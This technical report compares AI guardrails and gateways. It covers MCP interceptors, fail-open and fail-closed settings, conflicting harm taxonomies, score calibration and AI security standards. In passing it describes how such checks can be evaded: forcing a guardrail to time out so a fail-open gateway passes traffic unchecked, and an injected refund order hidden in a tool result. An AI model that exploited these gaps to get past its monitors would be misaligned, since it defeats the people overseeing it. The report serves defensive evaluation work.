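The revision also dropped `interceptor/executeChain`, a method that ran all the relevant interceptors in the right order and returned a combined result. Software kits for building clients now do this instead. They list each server's interceptors, merge and sort them, apply the ordering rule, run them and combine the results.

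This makes guardrails easier to write and replace, since their makers support two methods instead of three. But the ordering now depends on each client's kit. The Go and C# versions could handle a tie or a timeout differently, and the shop would find out only when it switched between them.

### Where the proposal stands

As of December 2026, the proposal has not been accepted. In late November, it wasn't in the index of proposals on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) website, and the copy of the group's charter there still listed "an accepted SEP" as a goal. Under MCP's *SEP Guidelines*, the core maintainers still have to review and accept the design. Its authors then have to complete the specification text, a working implementation and, for most changes to the core protocol, conformance tests.

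Interceptors are also outside the five priority areas in the roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) published in August. Proposals outside these areas are likely to wait longer and need a stronger justification. The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) describes a regular timetable in which a proposal must be final two and a half months before a release, which would be mid-January. Interceptors are very unlikely to meet that deadline, and the following release is due in September.

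The Go implementation announces its interceptors during the opening handshake between client and server, but MCP's July 2026 release removed that handshake. Clients can now request a server's capabilities separately, so the implementation should be simple to fix. MCP has also deprecated two of the features that interceptors were meant to check, one that lets a server request text from the client's model and another that lists the folders a server may use.

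Developers can already try the design with the Go package from Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026). The package includes its own modified copy of the MCP kit because the official one lacked the necessary methods. That is fine for an experiment, but a company that used the package in production would have to keep the copy up to date.

### Drafts from gateway developers

The Kubernetes AI Gateway Working Group, one of several other groups working on the same problem, has a payload-processing proposal in which an administrator would declare which processors a request passes through, in what order, and what happens if one fails. The proposal starts from web traffic in general, so it could cover calls to models as well as tools. Kubernetes working groups can't own code, so one of the project's permanent groups would have to adopt the proposal before it became part of an official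 interface.

The agentgateway project has its own interface for MCP traffic, called ExtMCP, and Microsoft has written a specification for an MCP Security Gateway. Other companies can build to either, but each is still a single project's or company's document.

An Internet-Draft from August 2026 covers the modes in which a proxy, or intermediary, can run. Internet-Drafts are working papers of the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and submission implies no endorsement. Drafts expire after six months, so this one will expire in February 2027 unless renewed.

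None of these documents is yet a standard that a buyer could require in a contract and expect several vendors to meet. Buyers can still compare gateways by asking which checks run first in each direction, who sets the order, and what the gateway does when a guardrail doesn't respond.

### When a guardrail doesn't answer

When a guardrail crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, a fail-open gateway lets the traffic through and a fail-closed gateway blocks it. In the MCP draft, each interceptor's `failOpen` field sets this behavior. The draft requires the field to default to false, so a failed check blocks the request unless someone has changed the setting. Clients can also set a time limit for each call, and a guardrail that exceeds it counts as failed. A stricter limit therefore causes more failures, even if the guardrail is no less reliable.

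Suppose a large retailer's assistant handles one million requests a day, and its guardrail is unavailable for 0.5% of them. A gateway that fails open lets those 5,000 requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them all. If 1% of requests are harmful, as in the earlier shop example, failing open lets through 50 harmful requests a day, and failing closed turns away 4,950 harmless ones.

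On those figures, failing open doesn't look reckless if harmful requests arrive no more often during outages than at other times. A guardrail with PolyGuard's error rates would miss about 950 harmful requests on the same day while working normally, so the outage would only slightly increase an already high number of misses. But an attacker who knows that the gateway fails open can try to cause the failure, for example by sending text so long that the guardrail times out. The 5,000 requests would then include those that the retailer most wanted to check.

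Fail-closed blocks more requests when each one needs several checks. With four checks per request, each failing independently 0.5% of the time, the share of requests that hit at least one failure is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. The gateway would block nearly 20,000 requests a day instead of 5,000. If all four checks go to the same server, they will tend to fail together and the figure will be closer to 5,000, but the failures may well come all at once. With even traffic, that would leave everyone unable to use the assistant for about seven minutes, or 0.5% of a day.

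For guardrails on its generic interface, LiteLLM lets the administrator set `unreachable_fallback` to `fail_closed`, the default, or `fail_open`. The retailer's 5,000 requests would get an error under `fail_closed` and go to the model unchecked under `fail_open`. Because the setting is in LiteLLM's configuration, the retailer can keep its policy when it changes guardrails.

In the MCP draft, by contrast, the interceptor's own description includes the `failOpen` value. If guardrail A has it set to false and its replacement has it set to true, a client that accepts these values will start letting unchecked traffic through at the next outage, with no visible change before then. A customer that swaps interceptors should therefore compare this field and ideally switch the new guardrail off briefly in a test system to confirm what happens.

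Some implementers would not allow fail-open at all. WorkOS reports that the developer of asqav-mcp, a policy gateway, and others in the discussion believed a gateway must deny any request it can't evaluate. On this view, a system that fails open and keeps logs may be worse than one with no controls, because the logs look like evidence of compliance. This is a strong argument against logs that leave out the failure, but it is weaker if the decision record clearly shows that the request went through unchecked, since the retailer can then find those 5,000 requests and review them later.

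The right setting also depends on what the check protects. If the assistant is answering questions about opening hours, an hour of unchecked answers will probably do little harm, while an hour of no answers will annoy many customers. If it can issue refunds, the retailer would be wise to block them until the guardrail is back. A single setting for the whole gateway can't allow the answers and block the refunds. MCP Hangar's product had only one setting, but its plan for following the draft includes a separate one for each check.

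When a mutator fails open, the original text goes through. If the phone-number masker is down, the courier's tool call still contains 555-0142. In the order that the MCP proposal prescribes for senders, the leak check runs after the masker, so it finds the number and blocks the call. In the opposite order, the leak check runs first. It would still block this call, but it would miss anything that a later mutator adds and the masker should have removed, such as a second phone number from the customer's file. A company that lets its redactor fail open therefore needs a validator after it, and that validator should fail closed.

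## Why the same verdict can mean different things

A guardrail returns "allow" when the content doesn't match its list of harms strongly enough to cross a cutoff. Both the list and the cutoff vary between products. A gateway that switches vendors can therefore apply a different safety policy than before, even if it still receives valid verdicts on time and enforces them correctly.

### Three lists of harms

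MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks and has members from companies and universities, has produced the nearest thing to a shared hazard taxonomy. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards for testing chatbots. Testers can switch off two, sexual content and specialised advice, if they don't suit the product. The other ten are a minimum, and MLCommons expects some providers to be stricter. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 4, most of them close to MLCommons's. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, which differ much more from MLCommons's.

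| Subject | MLCommons | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Allowed with a disclaimer | S6: not allowed | No category |
| Voting information | Allowed with a disclaimer | S13: not allowed if false | No category |
| Self-harm | One category, for enabling or encouraging it | S11: much the same | Three: promoting or depicting it, the speaker's own intent, instructions |
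| Violence | Describing violent crime allowed, encouraging it not | S1: enabling, encouraging or excusing violent crime | Any depiction of death, violence or injury |
| Insults about someone's job | Allowed | Outside S10 (hate) | Harassment |
| Privacy, defamation, intellectual property | Three categories | S7, S5 and S8 | No category |
| Attacks on a code interpreter | No category of its own | S14 | No category of its own |

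Two guardrails that followed these definitions could return opposite verdicts on voting information. "Polls close at eight", if correct, breaks the MLCommons rule when it has no disclaimer, but it doesn't break Llama Guard's because it is true. A wrong closing time with a warning to check it elsewhere passes the MLCommons rule but breaks Llama Guard's. Verdicts on violence can differ too. MLCommons's rules allow a school's history assistant to describe a massacre, but the description fits OpenAI's `violence` category. In OpenAI's sample, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence.

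Two products can also claim the same taxonomy but use different categories. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* attributes all 14 of Meta's categories to MLCommons, although the AILuminate list has 12 and puts elections under specialised advice. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models that uses the MLCommons list, reports that several organisations still keep their own definitions. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 guardrails on Singaporean speech using six categories of its own, one of which separates thoughts of self-harm from acts. OpenAI's `self-harm/intent` label covers both people who intend to harm themselves and people already doing so, without distinguishing them.

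### Advice about an overdose

Suppose the shop starts selling medicines, and a customer writes that she has taken more cold tablets today than the packet allows. The assistant replies, "You'll be fine. Drink some water and get some sleep." The reply violates the MLCommons standard, because it is medical advice without a disclaimer, and it falls under Llama Guard's S6. It fits none of OpenAI's definitions, because OpenAI has no category for medical advice and the customer hasn't mentioned hurting herself on purpose.

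If the reply also said "This may be wrong, so check with a pharmacist," it would become acceptable under MLCommons, which tells its annotators to look for a disclaimer and not to judge whether the advice is true. S6 has no exception for disclaimers, so it would still cover the reply. A much better answer would be "That's over the limit. Phone a poison centre now, even if you feel well." MLCommons accepts this too, because it refers her to a professional. But it is still medical advice, so a guardrail that applied S6 literally would block it, even though it directs her to the help she needs.

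If the customer writes instead that she took the tablets on purpose, her message fits OpenAI's `self-harm/intent`. MLCommons assesses only replies. Llama Guard does check users' messages, but its S11 category covers content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm, and hers does none of these. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) classified 174 categories from 17 taxonomies and found that 104 describe the model's output and only 15 describe the user's situation or the effect on the user. In the runtime classifiers it audited, only OpenAI's self-harm category concerned the user's own safety, and no taxonomy had a category for a child reporting abuse by someone else.

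All of this follows from the written definitions. A trained model can be stricter or looser than its definitions, so the shop would have to run these messages through each product to find out what it does.

### What a score measures

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe an open-source guardrail that answers "safe" or "unsafe" and calculates its score from the model's preference between the two words:

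score = exp(u) ÷ (exp(u) + exp(s))

Here u and s are the raw values that the model assigns to "unsafe" and "safe" as the first word of its answer. If u is 1.39 higher than s, the score is 0.8. Like the first guardrail's score for the threat to strangle the courier, it measures confidence, not severity.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, trained a guardrail to grade severity from 0 to 100. They suggest blocking at 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one.

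Scales can also run in opposite directions. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026) used two guardrails, FlowJudge (graded 1 to 5) and Glider (graded 0 to 4), that give their highest grades to the safest answers. A gateway that blocks high scores would block the answers graded safest and pass those graded least safe. Setting names can also mislead. Wang and Li explain that high sensitivity acts on weaker signs of danger, but they label a threshold of 0.3 "low" and one of 0.7 "high". A higher threshold catches less, so an administrator who chose "high" to be careful could get the most permissive of the three settings.

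A guardrail's scores are calibrated if they match how often messages break the policy, so that, for example, 80% of the messages that score 0.8 are violations. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced calibrated scores and promised that they would be much more consistent across future models. OpenAI now warns customers who build policies on the scores that they may need to recalibrate as it upgrades the model. A threshold can therefore go out of date even if the customer never changes vendor.

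### Two guardrails at the same threshold

Suppose a company receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It can choose between two guardrails, both of which block at a score of 0.8 and always return valid replies.

| Guardrail | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| B | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41.2% |

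If the company replaces A with B, it misses six times as many harmful requests and wrongly blocks a tenth as many harmless ones. Its dashboard shows total blocks falling from 10,940 to 1,699, which a manager could easily mistake for a drop in attacks.

Which guardrail is better depends on how much harm a miss does. Compared with A, B blocks 8,991 fewer harmless requests but lets through 250 more harmful ones, or about 36 fewer harmless requests blocked for each extra miss. B is probably the better choice if a typical miss is a rude message, and A if it is a fraudulent refund or a leaked medical record.

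Both vendors may have calibrated their scores properly on a test set. If half the items in that set were harmful, 99.0% of A's blocks and 99.9% of B's would be correct. In the company's traffic, where one request in a thousand is harmful, those figures fall to 8.7% and 41.2% at the same error rates. A calibrated score stops being a reliable probability when the share of harmful traffic changes this much.

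### What the buyer has to recalibrate

The company could try to recover A's catch rate by lowering B's threshold. Suppose B blocks 850 harmful requests and 3,996 harmless ones at a threshold of 0.6, and 950 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones at 0.4. Matching A's catch rate would then mean blocking twice as many harmless requests as A did. Because B can't reproduce A's balance between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones, the company has to choose a new compromise.

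Ding and colleagues found that retuning has limits with real guardrails too. They built a test of 4,000 prompts and replies, graded by severity, and used it to compare guardrails under strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm. Although they chose a new threshold for each definition, Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose definition than under the strict one.

Published benchmarks differ in what they count as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. In Wang and Li's results for the largest version, strict mode has the higher F1 score on the Aegis benchmark (91.4 against 76.0), while loose mode scores higher on ToxicChat (82.8 against 68.9). A buyer who consulted only one of these benchmarks could pick the wrong mode for its policy.

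To choose a threshold well, the company needs labelled examples from its own traffic. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten harmful ones, too few to reliably tell a guardrail that catches 95% from one that catches 70%. It would be more efficient to run B in audit mode alongside A and label a sample of the requests on which they disagree, of which there would be at least 9,241 in this example. Disagreements don't reveal attacks that both guardrails miss, so the company should also test both guardrails on known attacks and label some of the traffic that both let through.

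Rules that depend on categories also need changing. Suppose the shop uses OpenAI's `self-harm/intent` category to send customers who mention harming themselves to a helpline. Llama Guard has no equivalent category, so the helpline rule might never run after a swap. Llama Guard returns only "safe" or "unsafe" with category codes, so the shop would have no scores to compare with its old thresholds unless it ran the model itself and extracted them. Any alert based on the daily number of blocks would need a new baseline.

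### Sending the policy with the request

A buyer can avoid some of this work by sending its own rules with each check. Llama Guard accepts rewritten category descriptions, so the shop could add an exception to S6 for replies that refer customers to a poison centre. OpenGuardrails lets each request specify which categories to check and what threshold to use, so a bank could check for data leaks and fraudulent advice while a creative-writing site could turn off the political content filter. Other guardrails, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a full written policy.

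Written policies are most useful when the danger depends on who is asking. Mozilla.ai's experiment concerned chatbots for asylum seekers. Advising someone to contact their home country's embassy looks harmless under a general policy, but it could expose a political refugee to persecution. An organisation that knows this can include it in its policy, whereas a fixed taxonomy is unlikely to cover it.

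The guardrail then has to apply the rules correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The simplest policy has about 16 separate rules, some of which concern the right topic but don't apply to what happened. The next adds exceptions and conditions that let one rule cancel or tighten another, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest rewrites the policy in invented terms, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. To get a case right, the guardrail had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, about six on average.

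| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

On policies with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard improved from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time and the relevant context was already sorted. It seems able to apply many of the rules individually but has trouble combining them. However, checking a 29-rule policy this way takes 29 calls per conversation, which would be slow and expensive for a busy gateway. The larger models also made basic mistakes. GPT-5.5 sometimes labeled a claim as endorsed by the chatbot when the chatbot had only reported it or had rejected it.

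SafePyramid's scoring is stricter than most gateways need. A guardrail that finds five of six violations gets no credit for an exact match, but a gateway would still block the conversation. The test is also a poor guide to false alarms on ordinary traffic, because its conversations contain about six violations each. The scores exclude cases that a model refused to judge (7.9% for GPT-5.5), which a gateway would have to treat as failed checks. Stronger models have come out since June and may well do better. The policies with exceptions are probably the closest to what companies write, and no model tested was reliable enough on them for a buyer to trust its list of broken rules without checking it.

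Even translating a policy can change the verdict. In Mozilla.ai's experiment, three chatbots answered 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi, and three guardrails judged the answers against an English policy and its Farsi translation. Glider's grades under the two policies differed by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot, and FlowJudge's in no more than 3.3%. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or fail, reversed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. Glider judged each answer only once under each policy, so some of its changes may be random. FlowJudge may be consistent partly because it is lenient, since its average grades were higher than the human reviewer's, while Glider's were lower. A company that moved from FlowJudge to Glider with the same policy would probably get a much stricter guardrail.

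Reading the text alone also isn't enough to enforce some rules, such as a rule that legal information must be up to date. In a session described in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026), 35 people compared guardrails with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts matched 90% of the time, but in one case the guardrail with tools caught a factual error that the one without them missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2. Two guardrails with the same policy and tools may therefore base their verdicts on very different evidence.

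### Taxonomy, policy language or calibration data

Published calibration data would probably do the most to make guardrails interchangeable. For each version of a guardrail, the data would give the shares of harmful items caught and of harmless items flagged at each threshold, by category, on a named test set. A buyer switching from guardrail A to guardrail B could then look up which setting of B most closely matches its current one, or learn that none is close, before starting its own tests.

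Vendors could publish this now, but what they publish can be much less useful. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a single accuracy figure per category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Each figure summarises performance across all thresholds, so a customer can't use it to work out how many harmless messages a threshold of 0.8 would block.

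The main objection is that such data describes the test set, not the buyer's traffic. Which of Qwen3Guard's two modes performs better depends on the benchmark, so a table based on the wrong one could lead a buyer to choose the wrong setting. Vendors might also tune their products to a public test. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts from its chatbot benchmark secret to prevent this, but secrecy makes it harder for buyers to judge whether a test resembles their traffic. Someone independent would also have to verify the figures. Buyers therefore have good reason to keep testing on their own traffic, but even an imperfect table would give them a better starting point than copying 0.8 from the old product.

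A shared taxonomy would make it easier to compare incident counts, and vendors could adopt the labels fairly cheaply. But the labels alone achieve little, because their definitions can still differ, as those of Llama Guard and MLCommons do over disclaimers. Definitions precise enough to settle such cases would impose the same answer on pharmacies, newspapers and schools, which need different ones. Even with identical definitions, guardrails A and B could differ sixfold in how many harmful requests they miss.

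A shared policy language may be worth more in the long run, because customers could move their rules between products, as they already can in access control. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of guardrail "under-defined" because products differ in how they handle a policy and what they return. A common format could fix that, but it couldn't make two models apply a rule the same way, as the gap between Iris and DeepSeek showed. Even if every vendor accepted the same policy file, a buyer would need calibration data to discover such a gap.

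## What AI security standards require of runtime checks

An organization that has to meet a security standard might hope the standard will also make its guardrail easy to replace. It can check whether a buyer could replace guardrail A with guardrail B using each standard document alone. The document would have to specify the messages so that B fits where A was. It would also need shared definitions of harm and a minimum detection rate for the buyer to have much idea of how B will behave.

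No current AI security standard makes guardrails interchangeable. Most require a company to check inputs, outputs or tool calls, but let vendors define the messages their guardrails send and receive. The Agent Control Standard, a new specification for AI agents, comes closest. It defines the messages but doesn't specify what a replacement guardrail should catch.

### What the main documents require

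Europe's formal standard is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard defines guardrails as rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour, but the word appears in only one provision, which recommends that developers describe their guardrails in the system's documentation. Another provision requires companies to check and clean inputs "when designing the model" and when they revise it. If that provision is read literally, a company could comply without checking any live messages.

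EN 304 223 also adds work when a company swaps guardrails. The company must assess the security risks of any external component and re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use, which would include many guardrails. These precautions are sensible, and they would apply even if B accepted exactly the same messages.

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, to cover AI. The catalogue already has controls for validating inputs and filtering outputs, but they were written for ordinary software. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to select and adjust controls for five uses of AI, including chatbot assistants, single agents and groups of agents. (NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name in October 2026, following an executive order.) The project page lists a concept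 paper and an outline for predictive AI, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), but no draft for chatbots or agents, which are the systems most guardrails protect. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that NIST has also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. NIST says organisations can use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them.

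ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers runtime checks less directly. Stevens (2026) compares it with GATE, his company's set of runtime controls for agents, in *GATE v1.5 Roadmap*. ISO/IEC 42001 requires leadership commitment, a documented AI policy and supplier governance. GATE addresses none of these, so a company can meet GATE without meeting ISO/IEC 42001. Pillar Security's *Insecure Output Handling* links unfiltered output to two of the ISO controls, but those cover monitoring and information for users, not what a gateway should do with a harmful reply.

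China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be acceptable. Under that document, the service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A company could repeat these tests after replacing its guardrail to check whether its service still passes. But the tests cover the model and guardrail together, so a cautious model could hide a weak guardrail, and providers build their own banks of test questions.

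Three more documents come from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a checklist of testable requirements. The Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to raise awareness and sets no requirements. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of the list in September, drawing on thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, is now third. The Agent Control Standard was donated to OWASP by its developers this year.

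| Document | Status in December 2026 | On input, output or tool-call checks | Message format | How a company shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Check inputs at design; limit attacks through APIs; log actions | None | Assessment, with guidance in ETSI TS 104 216 |
| NIST overlays | Outline for predictive AI | No published draft for chatbots or agents | None published | Agencies assess their own controls |
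| OWASP AISVS | Version 1.0 | Screen inputs, outputs and tool responses | None | Internal review, audit or penetration test |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition | Describes risks and mitigations | None | Not applicable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | No specific runtime check | None | Certification audit |
| EU AI Act standards | Security standard in draft | Will support duties on robustness and security | Unlikely | Following a listed standard gives a presumption of compliance |
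| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since November 2025 | Check users' inputs; test outputs and refusals | None | Assessment report to the regulator |
| Agent Control Standard | Version 0.1.0 | Six required points for contacting a guardian | Yes | Agent and guardian declare what they support |

### The AISVS: many checks and no shared messages

AISVS 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, divided into three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* highlights, among other requirements, one to screen tool responses for hidden instructions before the model receives them. That requirement would apply to the shop's delivery note with its fake refund order.

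Drafts from before the release required checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls. The input chapter required a company to screen all external input with a set of detection rules or a classifier. *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance* required classifiers to scan every response and block hate, harassment and sexual violence. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* required a gate that compares each proposed tool call and its parameters with fixed rules before anything runs.

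Suppose the company from the earlier example uses guardrail A to meet the input requirement and then switches to B. An auditor can confirm that B screens every request, and the requirement sets no detection rate, so B complies even though it misses six times as many harmful requests as A. The output requirement has a similar gap. The assistant's bad advice about an overdose isn't hate, harassment or sexual violence, so a filter limited to those three categories would let it through.

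*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an unsigned review of the April draft, criticises the draft for omitting detection and false-positive rates. It proposes a method for deciding what is good enough for each control, rather than fixed thresholds. This seems better because no single threshold suits every company. Until OWASP adds such a method, the buyer has to set its own limits and put them in the contract.

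The control catalogue from FINOS, which develops open-source software and shared standards for financial firms, has a similar gap. If a check finds malicious patterns or sensitive data in an input, the firm must either block or sanitise the input. Guardrail A could comply by masking a customer's phone number, while guardrail B could comply by refusing her whole message. If the firm replaced A with B, it would remain compliant, but the customer would start getting errors.

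The AISVS draft requires application code or a policy engine, never the AI model itself, to make all access decisions. This would make swaps easier because, if the shop keeps the rule about who may cancel an order in ordinary code, that rule can stay the same when the guardrail changes. The draft also requires agents and tools to reject any message with an unknown field, but supplies no common list of fields. This could make swaps harder if the shop applied it to check calls. If B added a score that A never sent, the gateway would have to reject B's reply until someone updated the gateway's configuration.

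Buyers who cite the AISVS in contracts also need to include the version number, as OWASP recommends. C9.4.3 required tamper-evident audit logs in the April draft, but in version 1.0 it requires agents' credentials to rotate on a schedule.

### The Agent Control Standard: shared messages for agents

Telling a model to follow safety rules doesn't reliably stop it from breaking them. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them attacks, in which written instructions were the only protection. The policy violation rate was 26.67%. MCP carries tool calls but has no component that decides whether one should run, so that decision has to happen elsewhere.

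The Agent Control Standard (ACS) assigns runtime checks to a "guardian", a separate program that can permit, deny or modify what an agent does. In this report's terms, the guardian is a guardrail, and the agent's platform does the gateway's job of calling it and enforcing its verdict. The developers released version 0.1.0 in May 2026. In their Business Wire announcement, they argued that no existing framework specifies the implementation. They were promoting their own product, but the ETSI and AISVS texts support the claim.

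*Agent Control Standard*, the project's draft documentation for that version, requires the platform to contact the guardian at six points. Two are the start and end of a session, and the other four match the shop's checks: the user's message (or another trigger), the tool call, the tool's result and the agent's response. The guardian returns one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. LiteLLM's interface has counterparts for only the first three.

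ACS could also help with cases like the bleach answer. The guardian receives both the question and the response, linked by a session identifier. It would still have to keep the question until the response arrived, but the shop wouldn't need to arrange two separate checks for the guardian to see both.

To swap guardians, the shop would point its agent at a new one, and the two would start with a handshake in which each declares the parts of the standard it supports. Both must support the core. Optional profiles add features such as standard event logs, digital signatures, an inventory of the agent's components, and labels that record where each piece of data came from. A guardian can refuse a session if the agent lacks a profile that the guardian's policy requires. For example, suppose the shop's agent supports only the core, guardian A needs only the core, and guardian B needs origin labels.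 B can refuse the session even though all three products conform to the standard. A buyer therefore has to compare profiles as well as check for the ACS name.

Even if the handshake succeeds, the shop still has to retest the new guardian, because none of the profiles specifies a detection rate or a list of harms. ACS therefore passes only the format part of the test.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* aims mainly to make controls portable across agent frameworks, rather than to make guardians easy to replace. A company with five kinds of agent could then enforce one policy on all of them, which gives agent platforms a reason to adopt the interface. This portability doesn't ensure that a policy written for one vendor's guardian would work in another's.

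Microsoft's competing *Agent Control Specification* has the same initials, so a contract that requires only "ACS support" could mean either. Microsoft's specification defines a portable file that sets where, when and how a system evaluates its policies. Its verdicts are allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform. A translator could probably map "transform" to "modify", but OWASP's list has no obvious match for "warn".

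### The AI Act's new dates

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The shop's assistant would probably not be one. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, protect them against attacks and build in automatic logging. They can choose how to do this. If they follow a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that they meet the duties the standard covers.

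The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to AI security, helped shape the security standard and still describes it as a draft. EN 304 223 doesn't appear to offer a quicker way to comply with EU law, because its entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated EU directive or regulation.

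The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

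The standards have to be ready well before the duties begin, so the extra time is shorter than it looks. EN 304 223 spent three months in its approval procedure, and national bodies then had almost ten months to adopt it. At that pace, a standard that entered approval in January 2027 would pass in April, and the deadline for national adoption would fall in early 2028, after the first duties had begun. The Commission may be able to list a standard sooner, but providers would still have only a few months to change and test their systems.

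A company choosing a guardrail now shouldn't wait for these standards to make guardrails interchangeable. The Act requires results, such as resistance to attacks, which providers can achieve with any message format. The standards are therefore likely to require evidence that protections work and leave others to define how applications call a guardrail.

### Which body could host an interface standard

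The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation is the furthest along toward an interface standard for tool calls, because it hosts MCP and the interceptor proposal. If MCP accepts the proposal, support could reach many developers through the official software development kits. The proposal would help less with prompts and replies, because MCP doesn't define their format.

The IETF would suit a more general standard, since it specializes in messages between computers that different organisations run, but its current AI work concerns other problems. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two IETF working groups. One is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, and the other a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. The W3C, which sets standards for web pages and browsers, would suit the work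 less well because check calls mostly pass between servers. One of its community groups has been drafting WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser.

OASIS has more relevant experience. It published XACML, an access-control standard that separates decisions from enforcement, as guardrails and gateways do. It also hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The coalition has concentrated on guidance, including on securing agents and MCP, but OASIS has a procedure for turning a specification that members submit into a formal standard.

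Flanagan finds less duplication between the IETF and the W3C than one might expect. There is more overlap in runtime control of agents, where OWASP's ACS, Microsoft's ACS and MCP's interceptors do some of the same things. Forkast, a news site, reports that OWASP, the Agentic AI Foundation and NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative don't formally coordinate, though it expects their work to converge. Since the two lists of verdicts are incompatible, convergence will probably take deliberate effort.

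A forum called MOSAIC is trying to coordinate AI security standards. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a shared taxonomy that links the terms and controls in the participating standards. An auditor could use it to find the AISVS requirement that corresponds to a clause in another standard, but it doesn't help a gateway read a guardrail's reply.

OWASP could keep developing ACS itself, which would probably be faster than starting again in a formal standards body. But vendors may eventually want more legal protection. The MIT licence on ACS lets anyone copy and adapt the text, but it contains no explicit patent promise, unlike a final OpenID Foundation specification.

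## What conformance tests can and cannot show

Whichever organisation publishes a guardrail interface, buyers will want evidence that a product follows it. A conformance test can supply much of that evidence by sending the product prepared messages and comparing its replies with the specification. A detection test measures how often a guardrail misses harmful content and how often it flags harmless content, so a product can do perfectly on one test and badly on the other.

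### MCP's rule for testable requirements

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) ties its tests to the wording of its specification, which marks binding requirements with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD. Under SEP-2484, which MCP lists as final, a proposal that changes observable behaviour can't be finalised until it has tests. The tests come with a file that has a row for every MUST and SHOULD, giving either the check that covers it or the reason it isn't tested. Breaking a SHOULD produces only a warning. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes precedence and the maintainers treat the test as a bug.

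The rule is meant to stop developers from interpreting the same English sentence differently. A sample program shows that a feature can be built, but a developer working in another programming language can't tell which of the program's behaviors are required.

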